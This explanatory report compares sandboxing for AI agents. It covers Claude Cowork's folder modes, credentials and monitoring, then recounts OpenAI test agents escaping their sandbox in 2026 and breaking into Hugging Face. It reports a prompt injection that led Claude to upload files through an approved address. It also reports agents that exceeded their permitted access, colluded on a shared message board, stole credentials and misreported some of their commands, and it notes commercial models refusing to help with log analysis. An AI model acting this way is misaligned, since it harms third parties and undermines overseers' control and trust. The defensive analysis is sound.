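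### How an attached folder or a credential restores access

Claude works directly on the folder a user attaches, so there is no untouched copy elsewhere. Anthropic's *Security and data handling*, which covers the version for government agencies, states that the sandbox gets the entire folder and that Claude's changes are written straight to the disk.

If a user attaches a whole home folder to a virtual machine because that is quicker than choosing what to share, the agent can read the SSH keys and the AWS credentials file, and a mistaken delete command destroys the originals. The hypervisor's isolation still works, but it doesn't protect the folder because the machine has permission to use it. jai's casual mode would protect this user better, since it hides .ssh by default and sends deletions to an overlay.

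gVisor has a milder example of its own. According to gVisor, a command for trying the software out quickly gives the sandbox read-only access to the host's entire file system. Code run this way has a strong barrier between it and the kernel, but it may be able to read private files. gVisor recommends a different set-up for serious use, in which the container sees only the paths that somebody has listed.

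A credential has the same effect for online services. If the user copies an AWS key into the machine so that a script can upload a report, the script can do anything else the key permits. The agent could also send the key out through any destination it is allowed to contact, and anyone who obtained it could use it from another computer.

### Cowork's three folder modes

The damage that an agent can do in an attached folder depends on the mode. Anthropic says that Cowork offers read-only, read-write and read-write-no-delete.

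| Mode | Read files | Change files | Delete files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | yes | no | no |
| Read-write-no-delete | yes | yes | no |
| Read-write | yes | yes | yes |

If the folder holds a year of invoices and the user wants a total, read-only mode is enough, since Claude can give the answer in the conversation. If the user wants each invoice labelled as paid or unpaid, Claude has to write to the files. No-delete mode then keeps a faulty clean-up step from deleting any invoices, but Claude could still overwrite one with an empty file. None of the three modes protects confidentiality, because Claude can read the invoices in all of them.

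The modes also depend on finding a file's real location, so Cowork has to follow any symbolic link before it checks whether the location is allowed. A similar error with Windows junctions caused the deletion of 48,218 files.

Cowork asks the user before it permanently deletes files, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*. The prompt helps a user who reads it, but paid testers of Claude Code approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown. The same page advises people to give Claude a dedicated working folder and keep backups. Backups are necessary even with a perfect hypervisor, because discarding the virtual machine doesn't restore files the agent has changed in that folder.

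### Credentials outside the machine

Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the host's keychain, the operating system's encrypted password store, and gives the virtual machine only a session token that can be revoked. Anthropic argues that a credential that never enters the sandbox can't be stolen from it, whether the threat comes from a careless user, a model with an unexpected plan or an attacker.

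Cowork reaches services such as email and customer databases through connectors, links that a user or administrator sets up. In the government version, the desktop application calls the service from outside the sandbox and supplies the stored login. In cloud sessions, Anthropic's servers make the call, and the sandbox holds only session tokens, which expire within hours.

This arrangement hides the login from Claude but still lets Claude act through it. When Claude asks the connector to send a message, a program outside the sandbox attaches the login, and the service sends the message. Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* points out that a connector can do anything the user may do in that service. A connector that can write Slack messages in the user's name, for example, offers an easy way to send data out.

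Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* says that administrators can allow a connector's read actions and disable its write actions for the whole organisation. In the government version, they can also require the user to approve every use of a particular tool, and users can't loosen either setting.

### Why the control program left the virtual machine

In Cowork's original design, even the agent loop ran inside the virtual machine. The agent loop is the program that passes text to the model and carries out the actions the model chooses. Claude Code's loop runs outside its sandbox and can run a command without the sandbox's limits if a user or classifier approves. Cowork had no outside program that could make such an exception, so neither a persuasive planted instruction nor a tired user could lead to one.

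Cowork's agent loop originally ran inside the virtual machine, so any failure during startup made the whole product unusable. Anthropic therefore moved the loop to the host and left shell commands and model-written code inside. Claude can now answer the user and help find the fault when the machine won't start. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, the file and web tools still work then, while shell commands report that the workspace is unavailable. This is safer than Claude Code's default, which runs commands without a sandbox if the sandbox can't start.

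Anthropic considers the move's effect on security minimal because the virtual machine still limits the code that the agent runs. That is right for shell commands, but Claude's own tools for reading and writing files now run on the host, where Anthropic's permission software, instead of the hypervisor, keeps them inside the attached folders. In Anthropic's experience, established components such as hypervisors were reliable, and the flaws were in the software it wrote around them. By that standard, the move weakened security slightly more than Anthropic acknowledges.

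Anthropic also moved local MCP servers, the tool servers that run on the user's computer, from the virtual machine to the host. Inside the virtual machine they were harder to audit and tended to break when it updated, and some needed to reach local programs such as databases. On the host they run with ordinary user permissions, so a faulty or malicious server can delete the home folder even if the virtual machine works as intended. Anthropic lets administrators decide which servers, if any, to allow.

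The later cloud version runs the agent loop and the code together again, in a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers. That sandbox can't reach the user's home or company network. Claude requests local files through the desktop application, which allows access only to connected folders. Claude then works on those files on Anthropic's servers, which may rule out the cloud version for some companies.

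Computer use bypasses these protections by letting Claude click and type in the user's own applications. Anthropic says there is no sandbox between Claude and the screen. Claude can delete files outside the connected folders through an application the user has approved, and the deletion prompt doesn't apply.

### Files that left through an approved destination

Cowork checks outgoing connections against an allowlist, which includes the address of Anthropic's API because the product can't work without it. An outside party reported to Anthropic that an attacker could also use this address to extract a user's files.

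In the reported case, a malicious file in the attached folder contained hidden instructions. Claude followed them and uploaded other files from the folder to an Anthropic account that the attacker controlled. Every part of the sandbox worked as Anthropic had designed it, and the proxy allowed the upload because the destination was approved.

The repair makes the proxy check whose session a request belongs to as well as its destination. The proxy now rejects requests to Anthropic's API that don't carry the token issued to that virtual machine. Anthropic put this check inside the machine because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. The check could fail if an agent took control of the whole guest system. In cloud sessions, all traffic leaving the sandbox passes through an external proxy that the sandbox can't reconfigure.

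Anthropic concluded that an allowlist entry grants a capability. Allowing a host permits every function a program can reach there, including functions the list's writer didn't know about. GitHub, for example, stores a team's private code but also let the Nx attackers publish their victims' secrets. A shared storage service holds the company's folders and a stranger's at the same address. A useful entry would therefore name the account and the permitted operations along with the host, and the proxy would need a check specific to each service to enforce them. Anthropic could do that for its own interface. A company that allows twenty outside services would need twenty such checks or have to accept the remaining risk.

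Anthropic also says that its model-based defences couldn't have helped here because there was nothing unusual to catch. That seems too pessimistic, because the instructions came from a file and had nothing to do with the user's request. A classifier therefore had something to detect, even though nothing stopped the upload. The claim fits the case of the employee who pasted in a malicious prompt much better.

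Anthropic ran the service that received the files and could in principle have deleted them from the attacker's account, but it couldn't delete copies the attacker had already downloaded.

The allowlist has other limits. Anthropic notes that Cowork's network permissions don't apply to web search, its tool for fetching web pages, or MCP servers. Filters can also have bugs. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, October 2026) reports a flaw in the network filter of Vercel Sandbox, a service for running code in isolation. The flaw could let an agent send data to unapproved destinations, though the researchers who found it knew of no attack that had used it.

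### Isolation hides the agent from security software

Many companies install endpoint detection software on employees' computers to monitor which programs run, which files they open and where they connect, and to raise an alarm if something looks wrong. When companies evaluated Cowork, their security teams asked why this software couldn't see what Claude was doing. The virtual machine that contains Claude also blocks the software from inspecting the commands run inside it, because the whole machine appears as a single process from the host.

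In May 2026, Anthropic offered event logs that administrators could export afterwards, and acknowledged that this wasn't the same as live monitoring. A company might learn on Tuesday that Claude had uploaded files on Monday, too late to stop the upload but soon enough to replace a key or warn a customer.

The exports have since improved. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* describes a real-time stream of events that a company can send to its own monitoring tools. An identifier links everything Claude did in response to one prompt, and the stream records whether the user approved each action. Because the records go to the company's own collector, an agent confined to the sandbox can't easily rewrite them.

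By default, however, the stream leaves out most of what an investigator would want. It records the tool's name, whether the call succeeded, how long it took, and which folders the user connected. File paths, commands and prompt text appear only if the company turns on content capture, and never for sessions started on the web or a phone. For the upload to the attacker's account, the default record might show only that a shell command had succeeded. Content capture would probably show the command, but it would also copy confidential material into the logs, which would then need protection too.

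Operators can strengthen isolation and still monitor what an agent does. gVisor handles every system call that sandboxed code makes, and its monitoring feature can use those calls to detect intrusions. A virtual machine could also run a monitoring program inside the guest, although an agent that took control of the guest might be able to switch it off. Anthropic's decision to move local tool servers to the host made them easier to audit but removed their containment.

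### The four test actions in a container and a virtual machine

The table covers shell commands and model-written code, and the last row also includes connectors. The second column of results assumes Cowork's local virtual machine with one ordinary folder attached. The third assumes a virtual machine with the same network limits, but with the whole home folder attached read-write and a service's credential stored inside.

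| Action | claude.ai container | Cowork, one folder | Home folder and credential supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete files outside the project | user's files out of reach | user's other files out of reach | succeeds within the home folder |
| Read a credential file | fails unless the user uploaded it | fails unless it is in the attached folder | succeeds |
| Send data to an unknown host | refused unless the network settings allow the host | refused unless the host is on the allowlist | refused unless the host is on the allowlist |
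| Delete an online record with the user's credential | succeeds if a connector permits it | succeeds if a connector permits it | succeeds if a connector or the allowlist permits it |

Cowork's results are good for the first two actions if the user chooses the folder carefully and doesn't add a local tool server or turn on computer use. Its result for the third depends on how much an approved destination allows.

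For the fourth, suppose a user asks Cowork to remove duplicate entries from a customer database, and Claude deletes a real customer by mistake. Because the connector presents a valid login, the service deletes the record. The virtual machine plays no part in this, so a stronger one would not help. In the mode that approves actions automatically, Claude normally reviews each action first, but it skips connector tools that the user has set to "Always allow" unless the connector labels them as destructive. If the delete tool is set to "Always allow" and lacks that label, the deletion could go through unchecked.

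Destroying the virtual machine afterwards doesn't restore the deleted customer record. The company might be able to recover it from the service, if the service keeps deleted records for a while, or from its own export of the database. If neither option exists, the company needs to disable the connector's delete action beforehand and have a person remove the duplicates that Claude finds.

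## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on its own servers got out of their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI also had extensive logs, which contained signs of trouble almost three months before it stopped the tests.

### The boundary and the service that failed

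The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use security flaws. To pass a task, an agent has to break into a target program and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. According to OpenAI's technical report, each run had its own container, separate from the company's internal systems and the public internet. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work to measure the models' full ability, so containment depended on the containers and network limits.

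The agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI let them contact an internal package store, its own installation of JFrog's Artifactory. The store could download software from the internet, which the agents could not access directly, and many runs shared it. The agents used it to reach the internet and to leave messages for each other, although OpenAI had meant to prevent both. As with Cowork's approved addresses, permission to contact the store let the agents do more than OpenAI intended.

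Many agents looked for a way out of the sandbox because they were stuck on their tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board were among those 198.

### How far the agents got

OpenAI let two people from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research examine the agents' records over six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most took no part. Some found the board but refused to join in, and one called the activity "clearly unethical".

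METR's inquiry concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not cover OpenAI's response. The investigators had over a thousand very long transcripts, so they used AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to do much of the reading. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR says this removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise.

At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the live workers that process datasets and gained full control of at least one machine. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for cloud accounts, the company's private network and its messaging system. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's finding that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed related to the tests. *The OpenAI–Hugging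 Face Incident in Plain English* points out that this number covers only customer data and greatly understates the reach of the intrusion.

The agents gained nothing from the break-in. Many already had their flags but wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, whereas Hugging Face concluded that they wanted the answers.

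### From the first trace to disclosure

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report. The date Hugging Face cut the agents' access comes from *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since first trace |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | agents write their first file to the package store | 0 |
| about 26 May | an OpenAI team sees message-board activity and forbidden internet access | 36 |
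| 27 June | a monitoring tool raises an alert, and the test continues | 68 |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes the package store offline after an outage | 76 |
| 8 July | agents reach the internet through the rebuilt store | 79 |
| 11 July | agents enter Hugging Face's live systems | 82 |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts their access | 84 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | 87 |
| 19 July | a new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests | 90 |
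| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face | 91 |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part | 92 |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved | 96 |

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, gives a harsher account in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026). He writes that a team saw an agent posting to the message board in late May and did nothing, and that OpenAI acted only on 4 and 5 July, when the agents' traffic crashed the package store. OpenAI's report supports both dates and mentions no response to the May sighting. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also concludes that the company missed several warnings.

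Green's summary leaves out an alert on 27 June that makes OpenAI look worse. Responders correctly found that agents in an ExploitGym run were using the package store to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff then advised that the run didn't need to stop. Some people at OpenAI therefore knew the essential facts two weeks before the break-in.

The leaders who handled the outage on 5 July didn't know about the message board or see why it mattered. They treated the problem as a compromised server. Their team rebuilt it, removed the login that the agents shared, blocked the flaw it had found and reported that flaw to JFrog. Tests resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online.

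Green calls the rebuild a "band-aid" and criticises OpenAI for leaving a known flaw in the server's Linux kernel unpatched. The criticism about the kernel is fair, since agents used a publicly known kernel flaw on 19 July. "Band-aid" is a little severe, because the agents got out the second time through a flaw that nobody had known about. But OpenAI had just learned that agents would attack the store, and it still gave the same kind of agents access to it again.

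### Recording, noticing, understanding and stopping

Recording mostly worked. OpenAI could later date the agents' first file to the minute and read the reasoning behind many of their actions. But METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated misreported some of the agent's commands, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that no such attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two findings may concern different records, but METR's is a good reason to have something other than the agent keep a separate log of network connections.

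Detection partly failed. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that they weren't running on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring already knowing how this incident unfolded. An alert also achieves little if the person who receives it lets the test continue, as happened on 27 June.

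The most damaging mistake was failing to understand what the warnings meant. One team had seen agents communicating and reaching the internet, and another had traced such activity to ExploitGym. The people who decided to restart the tests didn't know all of this. More logging wouldn't have helped them much, because their colleagues already had the facts they needed.

OpenAI was slow to stop the runs even when it took an alert seriously. The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets from one of OpenAI's credential stores and took full control of a host machine.

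Hugging Face had trouble connecting warnings too. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several of the company's security systems produced signals during the attack but didn't raise the alarm as strongly as they should have. A language model that sorts alerts eventually helped link the signals, and the company cut the agents off about two and a half days after they entered. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the attackers moved through its systems over a weekend, and a serious alert now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

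### What the companies could rebuild

The two companies could repair their own systems but couldn't take back what the agents had read.

| What the agents affected | What happened afterwards | Kind of recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Machines and clusters | both companies rebuilt them | undo |
| Administrator accounts created by agents at OpenAI | OpenAI removed 22 in the first hours of 20 July | undo |
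| Stolen credentials | Hugging Face revoked and replaced them | compensation |
| A change that agents proposed to Hugging Face's source code | it never reached released software | none needed |
| Private code and datasets that agents read | copies had already left Hugging Face | none possible |

The harm in the last row would be worse if a criminal held the copies. OpenAI cooperated with Hugging Face and could restrict access to whatever was on its own servers. However, the agents had also copied rows from one private dataset into a public one, and uploaded a private archive to another public dataset in encrypted pieces. A stranger could have downloaded either before anybody removed it.

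A rebuild also doesn't change what a model has learned. OpenAI trained the main model involved while its agents could reach the first message board, and some of those training runs rewarded them for getting around obstacles in unintended ways. Rebuilding the package store in July erased the board, but agents running on this model set up another within days. OpenAI eventually locked away the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned.

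On 19 July, agents in a separate test found material that earlier agents had left in the package store and used it to regain administrator access. To recover fully, OpenAI had to find every key and account the agents had created, as the owner of a stolen cloud credential must find those the thief created.

### What the logs made possible afterwards

Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to examine. It first tried commercial AI models, which refused because the material looked like an attack. It then ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines, and says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

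The analysis helped Hugging Face work out which credentials to replace. The agents had disguised much of their traffic, and noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Investigators found the rest after decoding the traffic. Replacing only the secrets found by the simple search would have left the agents with the other three-quarters. Hugging Face also replaced other secrets as a precaution, which is sensible when the list might be incomplete.

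Some of the evidence came from an outside server that the agents had used as a base, according to the account Schneier on Security quotes. Hugging Face recovered the agents' logs from it while fighting off the intrusion. Few victims will get such a detailed record from the attacker's side.

The two companies also used logs to trace the intrusion to OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face didn't know which model was responsible when it announced the intrusion, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials, and that it had come across the address of OpenAI's package store in its own investigation. Neither company could easily have made the connection from its own records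 alone.

Logs can also offer some reassurance. Hugging Face's network records showed no bulk copying of an internal database, and its published software matched the expected versions. But *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* warns that the lack of bulk copying in the logs doesn't prove that no data got out.

### Delays in two other cases

OpenAI connected its agents with the Hugging Face break-in nine days after they got in. Its agents also accessed a portal of Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older people, on 18 June 2026, and OpenAI didn't learn of this until August, at least 44 days later.

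Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Claude models also broke into three real organisations, during misconfigured tests that dated back to April. Anthropic disclosed this on 30 July, at least three months after the earliest of those tests. That interval isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 44 days, because Anthropic may have found the breaches some time before it announced them.

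Delays this long leave little chance of limiting the damage from a stolen key. They also suggest that even companies with large security teams and detailed records can have a low chance of detecting harm in time.

### Whether a sandbox is enough

Green assesses other people's arguments about sandboxing, and the events he describes give reason to doubt its reliability. The agents got out through a service that OpenAI had provided because they needed it for their work. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand, so a lack of checking doesn't fully explain the failure. The company now says that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust. Anthropic found similar incidents in its own tests.

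Defenders of sandboxing can answer that this was a poor sandbox. An offline store of approved packages could have supplied the same software, and a flaw in it wouldn't have given the agents a direct route to the internet. A separate store for each run would have stopped them from leaving messages there for each other. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the remedies are old ones, such as isolating whatever runs code and giving credentials few permissions and short lifetimes. The attack on Hugging Face relied heavily on exposed credentials, which supports that view.

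But most organisations have some ordinary mistakes in their systems. A human intruder might miss them or give up, but hundreds of agents that share their discoveries can try many more possibilities. OpenAI's agents went from running code on one Hugging Face worker to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. A better sandbox would have made the escape harder, and perhaps prevented it, but its designers would still have had to anticipate every service the agents could misuse.

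Relying on a sandbox therefore seems unwise for highly capable agents that are actively looking for a way out, unless somebody can stop them at the first sign of a breach. The incident is weaker evidence about ordinary coding agents, because OpenAI had removed the usual safeguards, set some tasks that may have been impossible, and let the agents work on them for a very long time. In OpenAI's later experiments, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when it had the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and they measure only what the model tends to do.

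### What OpenAI changed

During the first response in July, OpenAI removed the package store from these research containers. By 26 August, it also required high-risk code to run in virtual machines, with one set of network limits at the sandbox and a second, independent set around the whole cluster. If agents take over one service, they should still face another barrier before they reach the internet. High-risk runs can get internet material only from a service that supplies stored copies, and only if their work requires it.

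OpenAI also extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to all training and testing that involves tool use by models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. The most severe alerts now page somebody at any hour. If responders can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under that rule, if the page went out at once, a test that raised an alert at 12:03 on 19 July should have stopped by about 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets.

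The rule also requires responders to have a reason to let a test continue. On 27 June, the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. The rule still depends on people responding when they are paged, and in August OpenAI was working on a system to end tests automatically if they don't. It was also adding decoys to its monitoring.

OpenAI had paused some training while it made these changes, and its largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August. It restarted that run two days later, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

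On 20 September, another agent got past a network limit during training and contacted an outside chatbot, which Green cites as evidence that such escapes are still happening. OpenAI stopped the run and paused other work with its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI had disclosed the escape by 25 September, whereas in the Hugging Face case 92 days passed between the first trace in the logs and OpenAI's disclosure.
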